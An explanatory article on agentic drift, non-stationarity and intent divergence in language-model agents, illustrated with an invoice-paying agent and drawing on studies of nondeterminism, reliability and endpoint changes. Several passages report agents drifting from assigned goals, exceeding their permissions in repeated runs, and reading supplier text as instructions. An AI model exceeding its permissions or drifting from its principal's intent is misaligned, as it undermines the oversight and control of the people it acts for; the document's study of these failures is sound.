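# Agentic drift, non-stationarity and intent divergence in AI systems with broad operating envelopes

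## What are agentic drift, non-stationarity and intent divergence?

Agentic drift, non-stationarity and intent divergence all bear on whether an AI agent keeps doing what people approved it to do. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out through a software tool, reading the result and choosing again until the task ends. Agentic drift is a systematic change in an agent's behaviour, over steps or over time, away from its own earlier baseline. Non-stationarity is change over time in the probabilities that govern a system's inputs, surroundings or responses. Intent divergence is a gap at run time between what an agent does and what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wanted. This gap can exist even if nothing has changed.

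Engineers and researchers often call all three "drift", but they need different fixes. If a firm finds its agent making mistakes in June, the agent may have changed since January, the incoming work may have changed, or the agent may have been just as wrong in January, when nobody checked.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a garden furniture maker gives an agent the job of handling invoices from its suppliers. The agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a scaffold, the ordinary software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory and runs it in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) splits this software into a "harness" and a "scaffold", and treats the loop as what separates an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow. Self-driving cars and chess engines also have such loops, but agents built on language models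 are new in the range of jobs that one system can attempt.

The company writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the scaffold gives the model at every step. The instruction is to match each invoice to a purchase order, pay if the two amounts agree within 2 per cent, and send everything else to the finance manager. The company also connects five tools that let the agent read the inbox, search purchase orders, look up a supplier's bank details, schedule a payment and send an email.

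An invoice for €4,180 arrives from a timber merchant. The model reads its instructions and produces a call to the inbox tool. The scaffold executes the call and adds the invoice text to the context, which is all the text the model can read at that step. The model then produces a search for the purchase order, and the scaffold adds the result, €4,100, to the context. The difference is just under 2 per cent, so the agent looks up the merchant's bank details and schedules the payment. A run is a single execution like this one, with all its steps in order from the first instruction to the stop.

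Most of what is peculiar about agents follows from the fact that results are added to the context. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes the same cycle and notes that tool outputs in the context influence later actions. Before acting again, the model reads the context, which may include a supplier's covering note, a bad search result or the agent's own remark from ten steps ago. The context also has a maximum length, called the context window. When a long run approaches that limit, the scaffold may use compaction, which replaces the earlier context with a shorter summary so that the agent can go on working.

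Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, a position paper on software engineering, writes the loop in two lines:

aₜ ~ π(a | sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, which consists of the goal, the context so far and anything the agent has retrieved from memory. The policy π assigns a probability to each possible action in that state, and the action aₜ is sampled from those probabilities. The new observation oₜ₊₁ then becomes part of the next state. Because actions are sampled, two runs from the same starting point can differ even if nothing has changed.

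### The operating envelope

An operating envelope is the range of tasks, inputs, tools and conditions in which a system is permitted or expected to work. The term comes from aviation, where an aircraft's flight envelope is the set of combinations of speed, load and altitude that its design can bear. During a test programme, the phrase means only the part of that range that pilots have already flown successfully. Both meanings matter for AI agents, because people can permit an agent to do far more than anyone has tried.

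Automated driving has the most developed version of the idea. The automotive standard SAE J3016 defines an operational design domain, or ODD, as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". According to the notes in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), these conditions may cover environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Real ODDs can be very narrow. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, gives the example of a motorway chauffeur system whose ODD covers only four-lane divided motorways in dry weather.

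A boundary of this kind gives developers a way to argue that a vehicle is safe. Under guidance from the University of York, the developer has to show that the vehicle operates safely inside the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, possibly by handing control back to a driver. The last two duties are an early form of runtime assurance, which means checking, limiting and re-approving a system using evidence gathered while it operates. The argument breaks down for level 5 vehicles, which are fully automated. The summary of the ISO specification in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* describes their ODD as unlimited, which leaves no boundary for the vehicle to detect.

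Shipping contributed the word "envelope" and a piece of useful mathematics. Fjortoft and Rodseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, trace the change of name to work on a terminology standard for autonomous ships. Regulators were approving such ships for particular operations in particular waters, so moving a ship could mean a costly new approval. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, proposed approving a set of states instead. Their envelope extends the ODD with a division of duties between crew and automation. The designer breaks the ship's work into use cases, each with its own state space U (say, waves under two metres, daylight only), and the envelope O is the union of them all. If every use case of a new operation fits inside a use case that the regulator has already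 approved, then the new envelope fits inside the old one:

for every j there is an i such that U₂ⱼ ⊆ U₁ᵢ, and therefore O₂ ⊆ O₁

In practice, the proof consists of comparing the permitted ranges of the state variables. This works for wave height because it is a number. The furniture company could do the same for the amount, the currency and the supplier's registration, but not for the body of an email, which has no such range.

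Several authors have nonetheless begun to apply the idea to general AI systems. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that most algorithm audits examine a system's general properties and ignore its operational envelope, and proposes a new taxonomy of conditions to fill the gap. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat the ODD of a language-model agent as a certified subset of all the world states it might reach. The subset covers physical surroundings, sensors and context, as well as who has authority over what and which social norms apply. They add an "autonomy envelope" (L, Π, H), which specifies a level of autonomy, a set of permitted actions and tools, and the longest stretch the agent may run before a checkpoint. For the invoice agent, that might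 mean payments up to €5,000 without a signature, the five tools, and a human check after every fifty invoices. This is a position paper, and the envelope is a proposed way to describe agents rather than an account of how anyone runs them.

The breadth of an agent's operating envelope depends on its task, tools, inputs and run length. "Pay invoices that match" has an end and a criterion, whereas "look after our suppliers" has neither. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* distinguishes domain-specific agents, which have a fixed scope and only the tools it requires, from general-purpose ones such as the coding agent Claude Code, which can edit files, execute commands and reach the internet. Free-text input widens the envelope in a way that is hard to bound, because anyone who can send an email can put something new into the context. Long runs multiply the effects of the other three.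 With five tools and four steps, as in the timber merchant's case, there are 625 possible sequences of tool calls, and with forty steps there are about 9 × 10²⁷, before counting what the agent writes into each call.

### What can change, in symbols

Write x for what reaches the agent, such as an invoice with its attachments, and y for the right response to it (pay, query, escalate). At time t there is some probability Pₜ(x, y) of meeting that pair. The stream of work is stationary if the probabilities do not depend on the date:

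Pₜ(x, y) = Pₜ′(x, y) for all times t and t′

The textbook condition is stricter, since it also requires any stretch of the sequence to have the same joint probabilities wherever it starts. In a stationary sequence, every invoice can still differ from the last, but the chances of each kind stay the same.

The joint probability is the product of two factors, Pₜ(x) · Pₜ(y | x), and either can change. A change in Pₜ(x) is input drift, which many authors, including Alenezi, call data drift. The mix of work changes, but the right answer to each item stays the same. A change in Pₜ(y | x) is concept drift, where the same item now calls for a different response. Alenezi compares a system's training data with the data it receives in production, but the same definitions also apply when comparing two periods, such as January and June.

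Input drift can raise the error rate even if the agent treats every kind of item as before. Suppose it mishandles 1 per cent of invoices in euros and 10 per cent of those in foreign currency. If foreign invoices rise from 5 per cent of the total to 30 per cent, the overall error rate goes from about 1.5 per cent to 3.7 per cent. Someone who watches only the overall rate will suspect that the agent has changed.

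A change in the agent's own action probabilities is a third thing, and it needs a little care. In Alenezi's notation the state s already contains the whole context. If nobody touches the model or the scaffold, π(a | s) is therefore the same function at step 400 as at step 1, and one might conclude that the agent cannot drift within a run. But what a principal sees is how the agent treats a given invoice, whatever has piled up in the context beforehand. Call that history h. The conduct on view is then an average over histories:

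qₜ(a | x) = Σₕ πₜ(a | x, h) · Pₜ(h | x)

Agentic drift is a systematic change in qₜ. It can come from a change in πₜ, for instance when the provider replaces the model, or from the histories. An agent that has read four hundred invoices and its own comments on them may respond differently to the next invoice than one that has just started. Strictly speaking, a change in qₜ is also non-stationarity, in the system's responses, but it deserves a separate name because it can happen even when nothing outside the agent changes.

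### How the three come apart

The first change is in the agent's surroundings. The furniture company signs contracts with a dozen Portuguese suppliers, and by summer a third of its invoices arrive in Portuguese. The agent matches and pays them by the same rule as the rest. Its inputs have drifted, but its conduct hasn't changed, and it follows the company's wishes as closely as before.

Now suppose that from 1 July the finance director wants a second signature on any payment above €3,000, but nobody updates the system prompt. If the agent pays a €3,500 invoice without one on 1 July, it makes a mistake, even though the same payment was correct the day before. This is concept drift, and it has caused intent divergence although the agent's behaviour has not changed. A monitor that compared July's behaviour with June's would detect no change.

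An agent's conduct can also change without causing harm. Early in the year, the agent searches for the purchase order first and the bank details second. By autumn, with a few months of its own notes in memory, it searches in the reverse order and writes shorter emails. The same invoices still get paid on the same days, but the change is agentic drift by the definition above because it is systematic and leads away from the baseline.

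Finally, on its first morning, the agent receives an invoice for timber that was never delivered. The invoice matches the purchase order exactly, so the agent pays it. Any bookkeeper would have known that the company does not want to pay for missing timber, but the system prompt does not mention delivery. Nothing has had time to drift. The agent followed its specification but diverged from intent, because the specification left out something the principal wanted. A specification is whatever states the required conduct before execution, whether requirements, prompts, policies, permissions, contracts or tests.

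### Rival vocabularies

These terms are not settled, and papers use the same words for different things. Alenezi defines data drift and concept drift under the heading "Behavioral Drift", although both definitions concern the agent's surroundings. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, uses "runtime drift" to mean that sensors become unreliable, delays lengthen and resources run short. It tests whether the system still keeps to its constraints under those conditions. Both usages belong under non-stationarity.

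*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) comes closer to describing agentic drift itself. It covers systems of several cooperating agents and defines agent drift as a progressive degradation of behaviour, decision quality and coherence between agents over long sequences of interactions. Rath distinguishes three kinds. In semantic drift, the output moves away from the original intent while remaining well formed, as when a financial analysis agent shifts from the language of risk to the language of opportunity without being told to. Coordination drift is a breakdown between agents, as when a router that hands out work comes to favour some of its sub-agents and creates a bottleneck. In behavioural drift, an agent takes up strategies absent from its early interactions, such as a compliance agent that starts storing intermediate results in the chat history instead of in its memory tool. The examples are recognisable,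 but they are illustrations, and all of Rath's figures come from simulation. Rath's definition also combines the question of whether an agent has changed with the question of whether the change is bad or unwanted. Because drift must be a "degradation", the invoice agent's harmless reordering would not qualify, and the reference to "original intent" brings the principal's wishes into what is otherwise a comparison of an agent with its earlier self.

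Goal drift is a narrower kind of agentic drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, use the term for an agent's tendency to deviate over time from a goal that its instructions explicitly gave it. It cannot occur where nobody stated a goal, so the missing timber case falls outside it. Arike and colleagues judge drift by the agent's actions and make no claim about what goes on inside the model. They score an agent under pressure from a competing goal against a separate baseline run of the same agent without that pressure. Rath's baseline is instead the opening stretch of the same run, which matters when comparing their results.

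The most confusing term is "intent drift", which has at least two incompatible meanings. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system in which every agent must submit a manifest before it starts. The manifest lists the agent's inputs, its permitted outputs, the network addresses and tools it needs, and the points at which a human must confirm. The paper uses "intent drift" to mean a mismatch between this manifest and the agent's actual behavioural objective, as when an agent declares data analysis but its code contains a network scanner.

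Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, start from the deploying organisation instead. They assemble an intent profile P from company policy, the role the agent fills and the developer's configuration, with company policy taking precedence over role and role over configuration. A function C then returns 1 if an action aₜ, in its context hₜ, is consistent with the profile, and 0 if it is not. An execution exhibits intent drift if at least one step fails:

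Drift ⟺ there is a step t with C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 0

The formula has a time index but does not compare behaviour at different times. A single violation of the profile on the first day counts as drift, so what Copty and colleagues call drift is intent divergence. An attack that the agent ignores does not count, because only the agent's own behaviour can violate the profile. A permitted tool call is a violation if the agent makes it for a purpose outside its role, so a list of permissions cannot replace the profile.

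The two meanings lead to opposite conclusions in ordinary cases. If the invoice agent contains code for copying bank details to an outside server, but the code has never run, Zhao and colleagues would find intent drift because the manifest omits that objective, while Copty and colleagues would find none because the agent has done nothing wrong yet. The reverse happens if the manifest truthfully declares that the agent pays every matched invoice, but the firm's policy forbids payment before delivery. Once the agent pays for the missing timber, Copty and colleagues would find intent drift because the payment breaks the policy, while Zhao and colleagues would find none because the manifest declares that behaviour.

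Copty and colleagues also do not treat the person typing the request as a trusted source of intent. If a purchasing clerk asks the agent to pay a friendly supplier early, against policy, and the agent does so, it has diverged from the company's intent even though it did what the clerk asked. Someone therefore has to name the principal before "what the principal wanted" has a definite meaning.

Whether drift is detected also depends on which stage of a run is examined. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of agents in small firms, separates drift from bad data and failed execution, so that an incorrect database entry is not mistaken for a fault in the agent's conduct. It divides drift into a query stage and an action stage. Query-stage drift occurred in every run that put the agent under pressure, and action-stage drift in roughly one in seven. Counting only completed harm would miss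 an agent that had gathered several hundred contacts it had no legitimate reason to contact but had not yet written to them.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) adds another term, for agents that exceed their permissions during a multi-step task, and sorts the oversteps by data, tool, scope and time. Among tasks in which an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83 to 86 per cent of repeated runs on average. This bears on the use of the word "drift", because a pattern that recurs so reliably from a fresh start looks more like a standing tendency than a change in behaviour, whatever happens within each run.

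### Useful adaptation is change as well

Adaptability is one reason to use agents. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes how a shift in meaning can invalidate the core rules that a conventional AI system has learned, and suggests that agents may have an advantage there because they can adapt. When Pₜ(y | x) changes, a good agent's qₜ(a | x) should change with it. The agent that kept paying €3,500 invoices in July was at fault because its behaviour stayed the same.

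Agentic drift is therefore not always a failure, and a drift score of zero is not always desirable. Suppose the finance manager tells the invoice agent that one supplier always bills in two halves, and the agent stops escalating those invoices. Its behaviour has drifted since January, but it is now closer to what the company wants. Arike and colleagues count only movement away from the assigned goal as drift and score movement towards it as zero, which is sensible as long as the goal doesn't change. A measure that uses the agent's first weeks as the standard would record the correction as a loss of stability.

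Even if the change is learning, there is still a reason to count it as drift. The January tests covered an agent that escalated half-invoices, so they are not evidence that the June agent is better, though it may well be.

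## How does an AI agent's behaviour differ from that of static software?

The furniture company could have bought an ordinary program to handle its invoices. A programmer would have written the 2 per cent matching rule into the code in advance. Even if the code contained mistakes, anyone could read it and work out what the program would do with a given invoice. Nobody can do that with the agent. Its system prompt contains the same rule, but the agent works out the steps for applying it only after the invoice arrives.

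### Executing a policy and generating one

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, bases an account of agents on the difference between policy execution and policy generation, where a policy is a mapping from observations to actions. Operators in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters of computers, execute policies. They compare the cluster's actual state with a desired one and apply a known sequence of corrections when the two differ. An operator can work for months without human help, but a developer wrote its policy before any particular situation arose. An agent generates a policy when it receives a goal in ordinary language and composes a course of action for it.

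The two are ends of a continuum:

fixed procedure → parameterised policy → planner or synthesiser → open-ended policy generation

Each step from a fixed script to an agent moves more of the decision about what the system will do from design time to run time. A script that pays every matching invoice is a fixed procedure. It becomes a parameterised policy if the finance manager can change the 2 per cent on a settings page, although the programmer still sets the form of the rule. A planner would take a goal such as "pay everything due this month and keep €20,000 in the account" and search for a schedule of payments that achieves it. The programmer cannot predict which schedule it will produce, but has specified every action a schedule may contain and what each action does to the balance. The agent has five tools described in prose, and nobody has specified what emailing a supplier will lead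 to.

Foster acknowledges that the distinction is awkward because a language model is itself a fixed function while it runs. In Alenezi's notation, π(a | s) exists in full before the first invoice comes in, so strictly speaking the agent also executes a pre-existing policy. Foster answers that its designers never had to supply a model of the task or list the relevant behaviours. The distinction is therefore partly about what people know. The function covers every text that could reach the agent, but no one wrote the entry for "second invoice from a supplier who disputes the first" or can look it up in the model's weights.

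That still matters a great deal in practice, because checks before deployment need something to inspect. A tester can examine the script's policy, but the agent is a generator of policies, and the course of action it will take on Thursday's invoice doesn't exist yet when it is tested. Foster's paper is an argument and contains no measurements. The technical features behind it are easier to specify.

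### A fresh draw at every step

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and as T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token.

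Conventional statistical models and agents both involve chance, but *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a paper on controlling the risks of agents in banks, distinguishes them by where it enters. A conventional model has sampling noise around a fitted estimate, and its users can characterise that noise well. An agent samples at every reasoning step, so two identical requests can lead it to use different tools, make calls in a different order and produce different intermediate justifications.

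They argue this point without measuring it, but simple arithmetic shows how quickly an agent's runs can diverge. Suppose a run has twenty points where more than one action is reasonable, and the agent takes its usual option 95 per cent of the time at each. Only about 36 per cent of runs will follow the whole usual path, though many of the others may still pay the right invoice.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

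In practice, a model's output still varies when the temperature is set to zero, even though the model then always takes the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why.

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because 1,253.4 does not fit. The order of additions can therefore change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In a demonstration, the lab summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

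The order of additions can change between identical requests because the batch size varies. A server processes requests from many users together, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. Many engineers instead blame the parallel design of graphics processors (GPUs), in which the order might depend on which core finishes first. The lab found that this is not the cause. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time, and the calculations that produce a model's output typically contain no operation whose order depends on finishing times. The server would always return the same answers for the same complete set of requests. But a single user cannot see or control what everyone else is sending, so the invoice agent's next token may depend on how busy the provider is at that moment.

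The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, for 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero, each 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

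The lab then replaced the relevant kernels (the small programs that run each operation on the processor) with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described building the approach into SGLang, a system for serving language models.

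*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's responses also change with the number and version of the GPUs, so fixing the batch problem does not make results reproducible on different hardware. The effect is greatest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before answering, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the chain and affect accuracy.

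A provider can remove numerical variation, though with trade-offs. Doing so would help the furniture company reconstruct what went wrong in a past run, provided the company had kept the whole context. It would help much less in predicting the next run, since even a new date on an invoice changes the input.

### Each step builds on earlier results

In the eight completions that put Feynman's birth in "New York City", those words stayed in the context, and every later token depended on them. An agent's actions also stay in its context and affect its later actions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers can describe the variation in a single model output statistically, but that it behaves differently along a chain in which each output becomes the next input.

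On one run, the agent handling the timber merchant's invoice for €4,180 searches for the purchase order by its number and finds the right one, for €4,100. On another, it searches by the merchant's name, gets three open orders, and picks an older one that happens to be for exactly €4,180. Both runs pay the same amount, but the second closes the wrong order, so when the invoice for the older delivery arrives, the agent will find nothing to match it with. The different search term has caused an error in the company's books that running the agent again won't undo.

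An agent's success rate on single steps doesn't determine its success rate on whole runs, because runs are path-dependent and each step can affect later ones. If the steps were independent and each was correct 99 per cent of the time, about 67 per cent of forty-step runs would contain no mistake. The actual success rate may be higher if the agent notices that an amount looks odd and corrects itself, or lower if it writes a false conclusion into its context and reasons from it for the next thirty steps.

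Ordinary programs also act on earlier results, but Foster identifies a difference in what those results can influence. Conventional software separates code from data, so the text in an invoice's comment field cannot alter the rule for comparing amounts unless the programmer has made a mistake. A language model interprets a supplier's email with the same machinery that interprets the system prompt, and nothing in the structure of the context marks one as an observation and the other as a command. Attackers exploit this, but an ordinary supplier can also introduce text that reads like an instruction, for example by writing "please treat all our invoices as urgent from now on".

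An agent with a memory carries such effects from one run to the next. For Richard and colleagues, this means that the system under test changes from week to week, even if nobody has declared a change. Eight runs of the same invoice are then not clean repeats of one trial, because the agent may have stored notes on the earlier runs. To make the trials comparable, a tester has to restore the memory and the company's database before each one.

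### An interface that the agent assembles

In an ordinary invoice program, a programmer wrote every call to an outside system, so a reviewer can read the code and list those calls and the conditions under which each one happens. The calls an agent makes in a session depend on how it interprets the task, as Narayanan and Nagaraj observe, so no one can write such a list in advance.

The company chose the agent's five tools, and the agent cannot call any others. But the company has not fixed the order of the calls, how they are combined or what each one contains. Looking up bank details and sending an email are each harmless alone, but an agent that does one after the other can disclose a supplier's account number. The effects of the email tool are especially hard to specify in advance, because an email can lead to anything its reader is willing to do.

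Even the list of tools may change. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent security, describes a control flow that is only partly settled before run time. It also discusses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which the software around a model discovers tools that outside servers offer. The developers of those tools are often independent of the firm that uses them. If the furniture company connected its agent to a supplier's MCP server, the supplier could add a tool or reword a description without the company editing anything, and the model would read the new wording when choosing which tool to call.

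### How often do repeated runs agree?

For a long time, most evaluations of agents ran each task once and reported the average success rate, which cannot show whether a second attempt would have had the same result. In 2024, Yao and colleagues measured pass^k in τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk. Pass^k is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one does.

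If an agent succeeds on 90 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

while the chance of at least one success in eight is above 99.99999 per cent. The same agent can therefore look almost perfect or worse than a coin toss. For a programmer who asks for eight drafts and keeps the best, pass@8 is the relevant number. A supplier who expects to be paid correctly every month should care about pass^8.

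The 43 per cent also assumes that every task has the same 90 per cent chance. Suppose instead that the agent always handles nine kinds of invoice correctly and always fails on a tenth, with each kind equally common. Its average is still 90 per cent, but pass^8 is now 90 per cent as well. In general, if pₜ is the success rate on task t and there are N tasks,

pass^k = (1/N) Σₜ pₜᵏ

For an agent with a 90 per cent average, pass^8 can range from 43 to 90 per cent, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks. An agent at the upper end is much easier to manage, because the company can send a person the one kind of invoice the agent gets wrong.

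Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this spread directly. Their outcome consistency is

C = (1/N) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where p̂ₜ is the share of repeated runs that succeed on task t. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if all five have the same result, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Failing every time counts as perfectly consistent. An agent with a 90 per cent chance on every task would score about 0.64 over many runs, and the one that always fails on one kind of invoice would score 1.

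The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 research and file-handling problems from GAIA and 26 airline service tasks from τ-bench, excluding 24 in which another group had found errors. Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability, which combines consistency with robustness and the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence, improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to solve a problem, so its runs can vary more.

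The team's dashboard gives figures for individual models. Princeton HAL's *Agent: GPT-5.5* lists 62.8 per cent accuracy with a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5 per cent with 0.84 on the other. These consistency scores average agreement in outcome, in the path taken and in the resources used, so they do not show how often the five results agreed. Two older entries for the airline tasks, Princeton HAL's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* and Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, separate the parts:

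| Airline tasks, five runs each | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Outcome consistency (earlier formula) | 0.423 | 0.538 |
| Similarity in the mix of actions | 0.825 | 0.845 |
| Similarity in the order of actions | 0.705 | 0.731 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 0.737 | 0.894 |

Rabanser and colleagues have since corrected a mistake in the formula for outcome consistency, so these two values can be compared with each other but not with newer ones. The two values are almost exactly 11/26 and 14/26, which suggests that all five runs agreed on 11 tasks for the older, smaller model and on 14 for the newer one. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points, while the number of tasks with full agreement rose by about three.

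Both models repeated their mix of actions more consistently than the order of those actions, a pattern that held across the study. The last row covers a different weakness, sensitivity to wording. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each instruction without changing its meaning and found that this sensitivity varied widely between models, although most handled tool errors and changes in data format well. Deterministic kernels would not reduce this sensitivity, because a reworded request is a different input.

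These measurements are limited because each benchmark ran with a single scaffold and 26 tasks is a small sample. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Reasoning models do not have this setting and ran with their providers' defaults, so their variation reflects both ordinary sampling and rounding effects.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, so consistency might follow as models improve, but they note that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. On a narrow job the gap may be small. If the invoice agent is right on 99 per cent of euro invoices, its chance of making eight correct payments in a row is about 92 per cent even with the least favourable spread of errors. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds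 on 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but they would not accept it as an autonomous system.

### Ordinary software changes too

Software described as static can still behave differently over time. If two copies of the invoice program start at the same moment, both may read an invoice as unpaid and pay it. Programmers call this a race, and it can make the same inputs produce different results on different days. A technician who changes the decimal separator on one server but forgets the other causes configuration drift. The bank may change the format of its payment service and break a program that no one at the company has touched. A program that runs for weeks may also fail to release memory it no longer needs and slow down until someone restarts it, which is a form of software ageing.

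Agents' responses to identical requests vary much more than those of conventional software, though this is a difference of degree. Race conditions can make conventional software vary too, but engineers treat them as defects and usually remove them with locks, whereas sampling is a normal part of how agents work. Dependence on earlier results is also a difference of degree if it means only that a system has state, because any program with a database has state. Using tools that appear at run time is another difference of degree, since conventional programs have long loaded plug-ins.

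Foster concedes that generating behaviour at run time is a mature technique, noting that Remote Agent, a planning system for spacecraft, generated plans from goals and changing conditions a quarter of a century ago. On Foster's account, the change is in what has to be specified before the system starts. Engineers gave Remote Agent and similar planners a formal description of possible states, actions and effects to search within. A language-model agent has to discover while running which observations matter, what a tool will do and whether an action is reversible.

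The lack of a formal model is the best candidate for a difference of kind between AI agents and older software. With a formal model, someone can check before execution that a plan reaches its goal, provided the model is correct. Without one, the plan can be checked only against the language model's own judgement or someone else's. The lack of a boundary between data and instructions is another candidate. Older systems sometimes let incoming messages carry code, but they confined it to a sandbox or let it select only among routines that the receiver had already installed. An agent has no comparable separation inside its context, so software outside the language model has to provide the permissions and checks.

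An engineer who suspects configuration drift in static software can compare the server's settings with the recorded ones and restore them, and the program will again follow a rule that people can read. If the furniture company restores every file and model weight from January, it gets back the agent it had in January, but it still has to run that agent to find out what it does with June's invoices.

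Conventional reliability engineering has long treated software statistically, defining reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say this approach requires a clear definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions, and argue that all three are currently ill-defined for language-model agents. Their claim seems too strong for an agent that only matches invoices, since the company could define a wrong payment, count last year's invoices by type and refuse any other type. It is much closer to the truth for an agent told to look after suppliers, where even the people who gave the instruction may disagree about whether a tactful email was a failure.

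## What changes around and beneath a deployed agent?

In practice, the furniture company could not restore its January agent because it never had the model's weights. It rents the model through an API, which its scaffold uses to send text to a provider's servers and receive text back. The provider can change what runs on those servers, and suppliers, tax offices and the bank can change what they send, even while the company's own prompt and code stay the same.

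### Users, data and the world

Some changes are public. Suppose a government raises value added tax from 20 to 23 per cent. An invoice for an order placed under the old rate is now 2.5 per cent higher than the purchase order (1.23 / 1.20 = 1.025). That exceeds the 2 per cent tolerance, so the agent sends every such invoice to the finance manager. The company could have read about the new rate months earlier, and the growing queue makes the effect obvious.

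A change in how people use an agent is harder to notice because nobody announces it. In the autumn of 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained that it was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team spent a week looking for the cause and found no single large fault. It did find that a growing share of sessions used compaction, and its tests confirmed that performance falls as the number of compactions in a session rises. Users were also connecting more outside tools, although the number of turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady. A shift like this in the mix of sessions can lower average performance on its own, as the extra foreign invoices did at the furniture company.

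OpenAI's team also found faults. Older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug in token selection, which affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions, sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence. OpenAI was investigating its own product, and Tibo does not estimate how much of the reported decline came from these faults rather than from users' habits.

### Tools and interfaces

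A tool's format or the meaning of its results, like its description, can change without the agent's owner knowing. Suppose a tool for looking up suppliers' bank details used to return the last account number that somebody had confirmed, but now returns the one the supplier submitted most recently. The field keeps its name and format, so there is no error message, and the agent pays into the new account.

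Many interface changes do no harm. When the Codex team compared the exact tokens reaching the model over several months, it found two extra newline characters around the section describing the tools and concluded that they had no effect on performance. An improved file-editing tool gave equal results with about 10 per cent fewer tokens. But OpenAI could make these comparisons because it had the old and new versions of its own software, while the furniture company could not compare versions of a tool on a supplier's server.

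### The model behind an unchanged name

An agent can be running on different weights the day after a bank validates it, even if nobody at the bank has changed anything. Narayanan and Nagaraj give this as one reason why a bank's ordinary model inventory fails for agents. Alenezi concludes from it that an agent has no stable final state and needs permanent monitoring. The model's provider can also change its serving software, hardware, default settings or its own system prompt. The customer usually sees only the name of the endpoint, the address at which the provider offers the model.

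*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often endpoints change. The researchers sent the same short prompt to 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the first token of its reply. They found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints. Six providers accounted for 36 of these changes over a combined 31 years of endpoint tracking, or slightly more than one change per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 0.8 a year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks.

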